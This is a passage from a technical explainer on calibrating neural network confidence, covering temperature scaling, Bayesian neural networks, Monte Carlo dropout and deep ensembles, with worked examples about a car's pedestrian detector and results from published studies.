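In the detector example, the scores of 3, 1 and 0 gave 84% for "pedestrian". Dividing them by T = 2 gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 63%. A T below 1 raises the confidence. The network's weights stay fixed, and a search finds the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on the validation set, which takes a fraction of a second. The top class never changes, so accuracy stays the same. The order of confidence across inputs also stays the same with two classes, but it can shift a little with more, because T affects a box where one other class scores close to the top differently from a box where many classes score far below it.

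Some of their results:

| Network and dataset | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 5-layer LeNet (a 1998 design), CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| 161-layer DenseNet, ImageNet | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| Text classifier, 20 News | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Text classifier, Reuters | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The correction worked on nearly every dataset except Reuters, which had little calibration error to remove. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) later reported that the correction reduced the calibration error of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 4.46% to 1.17%. Guo and colleagues had reported a reduction from 4.6% to 0.83%, so the result holds up well.

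In experiments by Guo and colleagues, deeper and wider networks had higher calibration error, and so did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The researchers say they cannot claim causality, but one would expect this pattern if overfitting causes the overconfidence.

More flexible corrections did worse. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the scores by a full matrix and adds a constant to each, has 10,100 parameters to fit for 100 classes. Fitted on 5,000 images, it raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 25.49%. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration was essentially one-dimensional, meaning the networks were too confident by about the same factor everywhere. But in Berta and colleagues' benchmark, a matrix method with penalties adapted to the number of classes and examples beat about 95% of its competitors on image tasks with several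 classes, and it outranked temperature scaling. Some of the benchmark's researchers had developed that method, but their code and data are public.

### Newer architectures

The 2017 results suggested that networks would become worse calibrated as they became more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers and found no general trend of this kind. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use the sliding filters (convolutions) of earlier networks, were both accurate and well calibrated, and they remained better calibrated than older designs after temperature scaling. The amount of pretraining data made almost no difference to calibration. One convolutional network had an ECE after scaling of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% when pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues therefore suspected that architecture was a major cause of the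 differences in calibration.

Later work by Hekler and colleagues suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The underconfident ConvNeXt had an ECE of 9.4% on ImageNet, compared with 3.8% for a Vision Transformer. After temperature scaling, the order reversed, with 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the transformer. On four medical image datasets, both old and new convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers.

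Training methods may explain much of the underconfidence. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) reports four training runs in which accuracy exceeded average confidence by 13 to 18 points. All four used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class below 100%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Both techniques train a network to avoid extreme probabilities, and the paper describes them as a known cause of underconfidence. However, it does not test their effect here by training without them, and Hekler and colleagues did not separate the possible causes either.

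### Why a fitted temperature may not carry over

Temperature scaling corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy on the validation data, but a distribution shift can change that gap. Suppose a two-class detector typically gives "pedestrian" a logit 4 higher than "lamp post", which softmax turns into 98% confidence, but in daylight it is right 88% of the time. A temperature of 2 reduces the difference to 2 and the confidence to 88%, which matches the accuracy. At night the detector still produces differences of 4 but is right only 60% of the time. The right temperature is now about 10, and finding it requires labelled night images.

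Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 16 kinds of image corruption at five strengths. Expected calibration error (ECE) was low under weak corruption but grew significantly as the corruption got stronger. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found the same with 16 pretrained image models on satellite and aerial photographs. Simulated cloud of medium severity cut average accuracy from 84% to 34%. For the models pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery, ECE under this cloud was 40.0% without temperature scaling and 40.3% with it.

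Temperature scaling can also worsen an underconfident network's calibration under distribution shift. The fitted temperature is below 1, so scaling raises every confidence. A shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, and the network's original underconfidence would have offset some of that difference. In Hekler and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling raised the ECE of one such network, EVA, by 1.8 points at the second-highest corruption level and 3.4 points at the highest.

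Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks to find a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs in one collection of chest X-rays, fitted temperatures on that collection, and tested on X-rays from another hospital system. The fitted temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82. On the new X-rays, temperature scaling hardly changed ECE but raised average confidence on wrong answers in all four combinations of network and condition, for example from 72% to 76%. Zhang and colleagues present this rise as a safety problem that is not visible in ECE. It is a real cost, but any temperature below 1 raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so the rise is no evidence about the shift between hospitals. The lack of a clear benefit from scaling is more telling. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the temperatures on only 202 images.

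A correction can sometimes carry over to new data. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states the conditions for one method, which gives more weight to validation examples that resemble the new data. The correct labels for a given input must stay the same, and the validation data must include every kind of input that occurs in use. A town with three times as many cyclists could meet both conditions. Night driving fails the second if all the validation images were taken during the day.

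### Subgroups behind a good average

Calibration is an average property, so a model can be well calibrated over a whole dataset but not on the cases that matter most. Suppose a detector assigns 80% confidence to 1,000 boxes. It is right on 85% of the 900 daytime boxes and 35% of the 100 night boxes. That makes 765 + 35 = 800 correct answers, so the detector is perfectly calibrated at 80%, and its ECE does not reveal its overconfidence at night.

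In the X-ray study, calibration varied within one model. On the second hospital's images, before any correction, one network had an ECE of 2.2% for collapsed lungs and 18.1% for fluid around the lungs. Averaging the two would give about 10%, which is far too high for collapsed lungs and far too low for fluid.

Testers can address this by measuring calibration separately for each group they have identified and labelled, but this needs a lot of data. If 100 night boxes are spread over 15 bins, each bin holds about seven, and chance alone produces a large ECE. Testers can instead use fewer bins or compare a group's average confidence with its accuracy, but these methods can miss errors that cancel out. No finite test set can cover every possible group, because night boxes can be divided further by whether the road is wet, how far away the object is, and so on.

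A badly calibrated subgroup also makes the overall calibration depend on how common that subgroup is. If the car moves to a route where half the boxes come from night driving, answers with 80% confidence will be right only 60% of the time, even though the detector's accuracy by day and by night hasn't changed.

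## Bayesian neural networks

Temperature scaling changes a network's confidence but keeps the one set of weights that training produced. Many other sets of weights would fit the training data about as well, and they may give different answers on an unfamiliar input. A Bayesian neural network averages all their predictions, counting the better-fitting sets more heavily, and uses their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

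### Averaging over the posterior

The method starts with a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights w that someone chooses before training. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, which makes small weights more probable than large ones. The likelihood is the probability that a network with weights w gives to all the labels in the training data D:

p(D | w) = p(y₁ | x₁, w) × p(y₂ | x₂, w) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

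Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / ∫ p(D | w′) p(w′) dw′

The predictive distribution for a new input x is then an average over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Gillis and Trappenberg credit David MacKay's work of 1992 and Radford Neal's of 1995 with first developing this treatment of neural networks.

A simple example is a detector with only two possible weight settings, A and B, equally probable under the prior. The total negative log-likelihood on the training data is 100 for A and 101 for B. A's likelihood is then 2.72 times B's, so the posterior is 73% for A and 27% for B. If A gives a new box a 95% probability of "pedestrian" and B gives it 40%, the posterior-weighted average is 80%. Ordinary training would choose A, which outputs 95%, even though A's average loss over 50,000 training images is only 0.00002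 lower than B's.

Ordinary training is already partly Bayesian. Most networks are trained with weight decay, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the weights, as *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) explains. Training therefore searches for the peak of the posterior, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, but it doesn't measure how wide the peak is or whether there are others.

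### Why nobody can compute the integral

The posterior density at any one setting of the weights is easy to compute up to a constant, because it takes only one pass through the training data. But the integral covers every setting, and trying just ten values for each of a million weights would mean 10 to the power of 1,000,000 combinations. Some simple models, such as linear regression with Gaussian noise, have an exact formula for the integral. Neural networks don't, because their output depends on the weights in too complicated a way.

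Most practical methods draw a manageable number M of weight settings from the posterior, or from something close to it, and average their predictions:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, wₘ)

The methods differ mainly in where the settings come from.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that Neal applied to neural networks, simulates a particle sliding over a landscape. The particle's position is a complete set of weights. The height of the landscape is the negative logarithm of the posterior, so probable weights lie in the valleys. Each sample takes four steps:

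1. Give the particle a push in a random direction.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps. Each step needs the slope of the landscape, which takes a full pass through the training data.
3. Compare the particle's total energy before and after. Exact motion would conserve energy, so any change is a simulation error. If the energy has risen by ΔH, move to the new position with probability e^(−ΔH), and otherwise stay at the old one.
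4. Record the position as a sample and start again from there.

If this runs long enough, the recorded positions follow the posterior. The early ones still depend on the starting point, so researchers discard them. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a related method from 2011, needs less computation because it estimates the slope from small batches of data. It adds random noise to ordinary training updates. It usually leaves out the energy check, which makes its samples somewhat biased.

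Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran full HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They did this to get a reference for checking approximations that need less compute, rather than to propose a practical method. Nobody had compared those approximations with the true posterior on networks and datasets of realistic size.

The main network was a 20-layer ResNet trained on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 simulation steps. Three separate simulations produced 290 samples each, and discarding the first 50 from each left 720 networks to average. In total, the simulations made about 61 million passes through the training data, whereas ordinary training takes a few hundred at most.

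| Method | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on corrupted test images | Same top class as HMC, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (between runs) |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |

On ordinary images, HMC had the best accuracy and likelihood. It was also slightly better than the deep ensemble at telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.85, though a specialised detection method reached 0.99. But on corrupted images, HMC was no more accurate on average than a single ordinary network, and it was less accurate when the corruption was strong.

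Nobody can prove that HMC has found all of the posterior. In a standard check, separate runs agreed closely on about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but the distributions of some weights clearly differed between runs. The experiment also left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image, and this omission probably made the ordinary network weaker than it would be in use. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the result on corrupted images.

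### Weights that the data never touch

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced much of the failure to the prior. Their simplest case is a set of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the first-layer weights attached to it are multiplied by zero and cannot affect the fit. The posterior for these weights is therefore the same as the prior, and each sampled network gets random values for them.

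In a Bayesian neural network, the weights on pixels that are always zero in training, such as those in the corners of an image, keep their prior distribution. This is harmless until those pixels are nonzero in a test image. If 100 of them take the value 1, and their weights have a prior variance of 1/5, they add a random number with a standard deviation of about 4.5 to the input of every unit in the first layer. In a maximum a posteriori (MAP) network they add nothing, because weight decay has pushed their weights to zero. The same problem arises with pixels that always vary together in training, because the data then leave some combination of their weights undetermined.

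Bayesian neural networks can perform very poorly on corrupted images. On digits with added fog or changed brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the 20-layer network sampled with HMC reached 44% accuracy, compared with 69% for the MAP network.

These networks lost accuracy as well as confidence on the unfamiliar camera images, even though the ordinary network still recognised most of them. The images' unfamiliarity therefore doesn't justify the high uncertainty. The Gaussian prior implies that an unused pixel may matter as much as any other. No engineer believes this, but engineers use the prior because they have no good way to express what they do believe. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* calls the effects of individual weights "non-interpretable",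 which rules out informative priors on them.

The choice of prior hardly matters on familiar data. Izmailov and colleagues tried three different priors on a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and its accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9%. Tests on familiar data therefore do little to identify a prior that will do harm on unfamiliar data. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues improved results on unfamiliar data with a prior that keeps first-layer weights small in the directions in which the training images don't vary. This prior helps with lit corner pixels but contains no information about what pedestrians look like at night.

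### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported that posterior averaging did badly even on ordinary test images. Their averages over posterior samples were less accurate than one ordinary network. The predictions improved when they sharpened the posterior with a temperature T below 1:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

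This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, not on the class scores as in temperature scaling. T = 1 gives the true posterior, and a T close to zero concentrates nearly all the probability at its peak. In the example with settings A and B, lowering T to 0.1 raises the odds in favour of A from 2.72:1 to about 22,000:1, so the averaged prediction rises from 80% to 95%.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy, loss and calibration were all better at low temperatures, and even T = 0.0001 did better than the true posterior (T = 1). On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. This is awkward for Bayesian theory, because T = 0.1 amounts to counting every training example ten times. Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier work had often used sharpened posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake. Inaccurate sampling didn't seem to explain why low temperatures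 worked better. On artificial data generated from the prior, their sampler agreed closely with HMC, and T = 1 worked best.

Izmailov and colleagues got a different result with HMC. At T = 1, their film-review network beat both a single ordinary network and a deep ensemble, and no other temperature they tried gave better accuracy or likelihood. When they reran the code from the 2020 experiments without data augmentation, the benefit of low temperatures disappeared. Ten altered copies of an image contain more information than one image but less than ten independent ones. The standard likelihood cannot count them correctly, and a lower temperature partly compensates for this.

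Data curation is another proposed cause of the cold posterior effect. The makers of a dataset often drop images whose labels annotators disagree on, so each remaining label is stronger evidence than the likelihood assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect, and that it has been hard to identify when the effect appears.

In both explanations, the problem lies in the likelihood rather than the averaging, so cold posteriors are weak evidence against the Bayesian approach in principle. They are still a practical problem because most image classifiers are trained on curated data with augmentation. An engineer therefore has to tune the temperature T on validation data, and the resulting uncertainty no longer follows from the prior and the data alone.

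### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as possible. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, give each weight its own Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Nobody can compute the divergence from the unknown posterior directly, but it is lowest when the following quantity is lowest:

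F = KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)] − E_q[ln p(D | w)]

The first part is a penalty for moving away from the prior, and the second is the total training loss, averaged over networks drawn from q. For one weight with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero if the weight's distribution matches the prior. With a mean of 1, the penalty is 0.82 for a standard deviation of 0.5 and 2.31 for a standard deviation of 0.1. Training therefore favors the narrower distribution only if it reduces the average total loss by more than 1.49. As a result, weights that have little effect on the fit stay uncertain.

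At each training step, the program draws a random number ε for each weight from a standard Gaussian and sets the weight to μ + σε. It computes F for the resulting network, calculates how F would change with each μ and σ, and adjusts them a little to lower F. The method is only slightly more complicated than ordinary training, but it doubles the number of parameters.

Separate Gaussians cannot represent dependence between weights. Suppose the data tightly constrain the sum of two weights but barely constrain their difference, so the posterior is a long, narrow ridge. If the two weights have a correlation of −0.95, the best pair of independent Gaussians has only 31% of the correct standard deviation for each weight. Networks further along the ridge fit the training data equally well but may behave differently on a new input, and samples from q almost never include them.

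This probably partly explains why variational inference agreed with HMC less often than the deep ensemble did in the table. Yet variational inference was more accurate than HMC on corrupted images, so a closer approximation to the posterior does not always give better predictions.

Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, tested a variational network on calculating the strength of gravity from simulated pendulum measurements, a problem where standard physics formulas give the correct uncertainty due to noise. When the noise in the timings varied between 1% and 10%, the network gave every pendulum the same relative uncertainty, while the estimates from an ensemble and a version of dropout increased with the noise. When the noise ranged up to 20%, the estimates from all three methods increased with it. Caldeira and Nord point out that a calibration plot can look very good for a constant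 uncertainty like this because the average is right.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network, measures how sharply the loss rises around its weights, and fits a Gaussian to that shape. The mathematics dates back to the 18th century, and MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992.

With one weight, the total loss near its minimum is roughly L(w*) + ½h(w − w*)², where w* is the trained value and h is the curvature. The Gaussian has mean w* and variance 1/h. If moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 2, then h is 400 and the standard deviation is 0.05. If the same move raises the loss by only 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.5. With many weights, h becomes a matrix of curvatures called the Hessian, and its inverse gives the variances and correlations of the weights.

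The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights has a trillion entries. Daxberger and colleagues review several ways to shrink it. One keeps only the diagonal, which ignores all correlations between weights. Another approximates the matrix for each layer as a product of two much smaller ones. The simplest is to apply the method only to the last layer and leave the other weights fixed. A last layer that connects 512 features to ten classes has 5,120 weights, so its Hessian has about 26 million entries, which fit in an ordinary computer's memory.

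For a classifier with two classes, the spread of the weights turns into lower confidence through a simple formula. If the trained network outputs a score margin f, and the Gaussian over the weights gives that margin a variance v, the corrected margin is approximately

z = f / √(1 + πv/8)

A margin of 4 normally means 98% confidence. The confidence falls to 97% with v = 1 and to 79% with v = 20. The sign of the margin never changes, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same.

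*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) uses this formula to show how a Bayesian network can avoid the problem in the theorem by Hein and colleagues, that confidence tends to 100% as an input is scaled up. The margin f grows in proportion to the scale, but so does the square root of v, so their ratio levels off and confidence stays below a fixed limit. A Gaussian over the weights of the last layer alone is enough to produce this limit. The proof covers two-class networks, and experiments suggest that the same holds with more classes.

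The word "fixes" in the title is a little strong, because the limit on confidence can be close to 100%. If the margin is 4 times the scale and the variance is the scale squared, confidence levels off at 99.8%. With 20 times that variance, it levels off at 81%. The Gaussian guarantees that there is a limit, but the training data do little to determine it, because the variance far from the data depends heavily on the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues show that widening the prior also lowers confidence near the training data, so somebody has to choose a compromise, often by testing several prior widths on validation data.

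Another weakness is that the approximation describes only one peak of the posterior. The regions that HMC explored had complicated shapes, and Izmailov and colleagues expect a single Gaussian to miss many good solutions. An engineer with a working detector may care more that the method needs no retraining, so little effort is wasted if the result is poor.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's units to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) leave it on, run the same input through the network T times and treat the T outputs as predictions from different plausible networks. They prove that dropout training amounts to variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that puts a probability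 distribution directly on functions.

For a network that outputs a number, the estimates are

mean = (1/T) Σ ŷₜ

variance = (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − mean² + 1/τ

Here ŷₜ is the output of pass t, and 1/τ is the variance of the noise in the data, which this version assumes to be the same for every input.

Suppose the car's path predictor makes five passes for one pedestrian, predicting that in two seconds she will be 2.6, 3.1, 2.9, 3.4 and 3.0 metres further along the pavement. The mean is 3.0 metres. The squared distances from the mean are 0.16, 0.01, 0.01, 0.16 and 0, which average 0.068, so the standard deviation of the passes is 0.26 metres. If the noise variance is 0.04, the total variance is 0.108 and the standard deviation is 0.33 metres. A planner that allows for two standard deviations would avoid the stretch of pavement from 2.3 to 3.7 metres ahead of her current position. Five passes give only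 a rough estimate of the spread, but passes can run in parallel, so using more need not delay the prediction.

Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the benefit on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii. Far beyond the last measurement, an ordinary dropout network made a confident and badly wrong prediction. With dropout left on, the prediction was still wrong, but the outputs varied enough between passes to show that it was unreliable.

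Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the spread of dropout outputs need not shrink as data accumulate. They prove that copying the whole training set any number of times leaves the distribution of these outputs unchanged. This is because training minimises an average loss, which copying doesn't change, and the dropout rate is fixed in advance.

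The spread of a network's outputs under dropout can stay the same however much data it trains on, as a network with a single unit shows. It has one weight w, and it outputs w when the unit is on and 0 when dropout switches it off. If the true average in the data is 3 metres, squared-error training sets w to 3. With the unit on 90% of the time, the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.9 metres for any number of training examples, whereas a posterior for the average would become ten times narrower with 100 times as much data.

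Osband and colleagues call their proof "somewhat contrived", since real data don't arrive as exact copies, and in a larger network training can reduce the spread by making the units redundant. The single-unit case still shows that nothing in the method forces the spread to match the amount of evidence. A later version called concrete dropout directly addresses this problem by learning the dropout rate from the data. But when Caldeira and Nord tested three methods on pendulums far outside the training range, the uncertainty estimates from all three rose too little, and concrete dropout failed most clearly.

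In one small comparison, results also depended on where the test inputs lay. Ataei and Dhiman (2024), in *DADEE*, fitted several methods to a one-dimensional curve. Monte Carlo dropout had a calibration error of 0.29 within the training range and 0.51 outside it, while the Laplace approximation had 0.39 inside and 0.26 outside. A Gaussian process, which is practical on a problem this small, had 0.07 inside and 0.15 outside. The networks had only about 400 weights, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to a car's detector, but they show that a method that does well on familiar inputs can do badly on others.

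### The argument over large models

Supporters of Bayesian methods argue that large models need them for reasons that accuracy scores don't measure. *laplax* (2025), which presents software for Laplace approximations, cites a 2024 paper by Papamarkou and colleagues for the view that Bayesian modelling offers principled approaches to open problems such as overconfidence, the loss of old skills when a model learns new tasks, and the use of prior knowledge.

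The main argument against Bayesian neural networks is the amount of computation they need. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a thesis that tries to make these methods practical, concedes that Bayesian inference does not scale to big networks and datasets as well as likelihood training does. Wenzel and colleagues wrote in early 2020 that nobody had publicised an industrial deployment of a Bayesian neural network.

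These methods are even harder to apply to large language models. HMC needed 61 million passes through 40,960 small images, while a large language model may be trained on most of its text only once or a few times. Variational inference would double a parameter count already in the billions. A full Hessian is a problem even for the last layer alone. With 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 128,000 word pieces, that layer has 524 million weights, and its Hessian would have about 270 quadrillion entries.

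Researchers have therefore mostly scaled up partial versions. In Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 timeline, the newest method listed under Bayesian inference dates from 2018, while the last-layer and single-pass methods continue to 2024. *laplax* is likewise a tool for research on approximations, and it works with networks already trained in the ordinary way.

Fine-tuning is probably the best opportunity to use Bayesian methods in large models. A company that adapts a language model to a few thousand medical questions has little data, so many different settings of the weights will fit it. The company may also change only a small share of the weights, which makes a Laplace approximation over that share computationally practical. The original training uses far more data, which leaves less uncertainty about familiar inputs, and approximating a posterior at that stage takes the most computation.

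Methods that need less computation may provide the same benefits without a prior or a Hessian. In the HMC experiment, an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks came closer to the posterior's predictions than variational inference did, although many researchers don't regard such an ensemble as Bayesian. On corrupted images, the ensemble was six percentage points more accurate than the posterior it approximates. This result counts against the view of Izmailov and colleagues that the ensemble's good performance is a reason to want more accurate Bayesian inference.

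## Ensembles of networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. The ensemble's answer is the average of their predictions, and their disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The method needs no explicit prior and hardly changes how engineers train a network. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed it as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks.

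### Training and combining the networks

The procedure has four steps:

1. Create M networks of the same design and give each one its own random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
2. Train each network on the whole training set, in its own random order, with a proper scoring rule as the loss. For a classifier, this can be the usual negative log-likelihood. A network that predicts a number has one output for the mean and one for the variance, as in the two-head design.
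3. Run a new input through all the networks and average their predictive distributions, with equal weights.
4. Compare the separate predictions. If they are far apart, treat the answer with suspicion.

Older ensembles often trained each member on a random resample of the data so that the members would differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples. They also tried adding examples altered slightly to raise the loss. On one of their two image datasets, this helped less as the number of networks grew.

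When the networks predict a number, the ensemble's mean and variance are

μ\* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ\*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ\*²

The second formula equals the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose five path predictors estimate how many metres a pedestrian will walk in the next two seconds:

| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (m) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
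| Variance (m²) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The ensemble's mean is 3.0 metres. The average variance is 0.20 and the variance of the means is 0.416, so the total variance is 0.616 and the standard deviation is 0.78 metres. If all five networks had predicted 3.0 metres, the standard deviation would be 0.45 metres. A common shortcut is to train networks that output only a mean and use the spread of those means as the uncertainty, which in this example would leave out the average variance of 0.20.

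For classifiers, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure disagreement by adding up the KL divergences between each network's prediction and the average prediction. The sum is M times the mutual information from the entropy formula, where M is the number of networks.

On ImageNet, the error rate was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The negative log-likelihood fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then 0.79, so five networks gave almost nine-tenths of the improvement that ten did. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on pictures of letters. Uncertainty about the letters rose quickly as the ensemble grew, while Monte Carlo dropout still gave very confident predictions for some of them.

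### Why separate starts give different functions

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) examines the shape of the loss to explain why the networks in an ensemble disagree despite having the same design and training data. Training moves the weights downhill from their starting point, and a large network's loss has many separate low regions, so networks with different starting weights can end up in different regions.

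Networks with different weights can make the same predictions. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but never the output. Fort and colleagues therefore compared predictions directly. Networks with different starting weights reached similar accuracy but disagreed about many images, whereas snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed.

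They also sampled networks from the neighbourhood of one trained solution, which is roughly what dropout and variational inference do. They gave photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how far the predictions diverged. The divergence was 0.384 between networks trained from different starting points and at most 0.155 between samples from around one solution. When the samples came from independent Gaussians over the weights, it was 0.034. Samples could have very different weights and still make nearly the same predictions.

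The starting weights and the order of the training data both contributed to the networks' disagreement, but the starting weights mattered more. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate on ten classes would disagree on about 19% of images if their errors were independent. Separately trained networks disagreed less than this kind of calculation predicts, so their errors were not independent.

### The dispute over whether an ensemble is Bayesian

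Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is right and gives that model an increasing share of the weight as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining its members however much data there is, which can help if none of them is right.

Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that ensembles are better understood as approximate Bayesian averaging. The posterior of a large network has many peaks. An ensemble takes one network from each of several peaks, while a method such as variational inference usually explores only one peak. Gillis and Trappenberg describe two other links between ensembles and Bayesian inference. Pearce and colleagues pull each network's weights towards a separate random draw from the prior during training, which makes the ensemble approximate the posterior. In 2023, Wild and colleagues established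 a more rigorous connection between ordinary ensembles and variational inference.

Ordinary training doesn't weight the networks by their posterior probability, which is a problem for the Bayesian reading. In the earlier example with weight settings A and B, A had a posterior probability of 73%, and the averaged confidence in "pedestrian" was 80%. An ensemble with one network at each setting would weight them equally, and its confidence would be 67.5%. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) calls the ensemble's variance a "practical but heuristic measure of uncertainty".

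How much the networks disagree also depends on choices such as batch size, learning rate and weight decay. Heiss and colleagues point out that engineers usually make these choices without considering disagreement, so there is little reason to expect the networks to disagree by the right amount.

In practice, an ensemble's test results matter more than whether it is called Bayesian, and in the HMC experiment the ensemble outperformed the posterior itself on corrupted images. But anyone who treats an ensemble's spread as the width of a posterior is relying on an uncalibrated number.

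### Seven methods on increasingly corrupted data

The best-known evidence for ensembles comes from Ovadia and colleagues, whose tests of temperature scaling were part of a larger comparison. They compared an ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, versions of the last two that apply only to the last layer, and an ensemble of ten networks. The main tasks were:

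- handwritten digits, which they rotated or moved sideways by increasing amounts
- the corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs from the temperature-scaling tests
- newsgroup posts on ten topics, followed by posts on ten other topics and then by unrelated text
- 37 million records of online advertisements, in which they replaced a growing share of the features with random values

The table gives results for the two photograph datasets. The Brier scores, which here sum the squared errors over all classes, are medians over the corrupted test sets. The ECE values are upper quartiles, so a quarter of those test sets had a higher ECE.

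| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier score | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet Brier score | ImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.425 | 28.8% | 0.733 | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 18.0% | 0.726 | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 17.4% | 0.754 | 10.9% |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 18.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 29.2% | 0.723 | 12.3% |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 | 27.5% | 0.766 | 14.8% |
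| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 11.0% | 0.667 | 5.3% |

Every method got worse as the corruption increased. Most of the methods were about equally well calibrated under weak corruption, but the ensemble was clearly the best calibrated under strong corruption. On the newsgroup posts, only the ensemble was consistently less certain about the unfamiliar topics than about the familiar ones.

Other methods sometimes beat the ensemble. On the digits, variational inference had the worst accuracy on ordinary test images but the best Brier score after large rotations and shifts. On the advertisements, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the features were random. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking on digits doesn't carry over to other datasets.

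The ensemble's confidence was still unreliable. In an additional test, the networks learned to classify DNA from ten kinds of bacteria and then received a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar kinds. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### Whether one larger network does as well

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks, which did not help under medium or strong corruption. But doubling the filters only about quadruples the number of weights, so these networks were still smaller than the ensemble.

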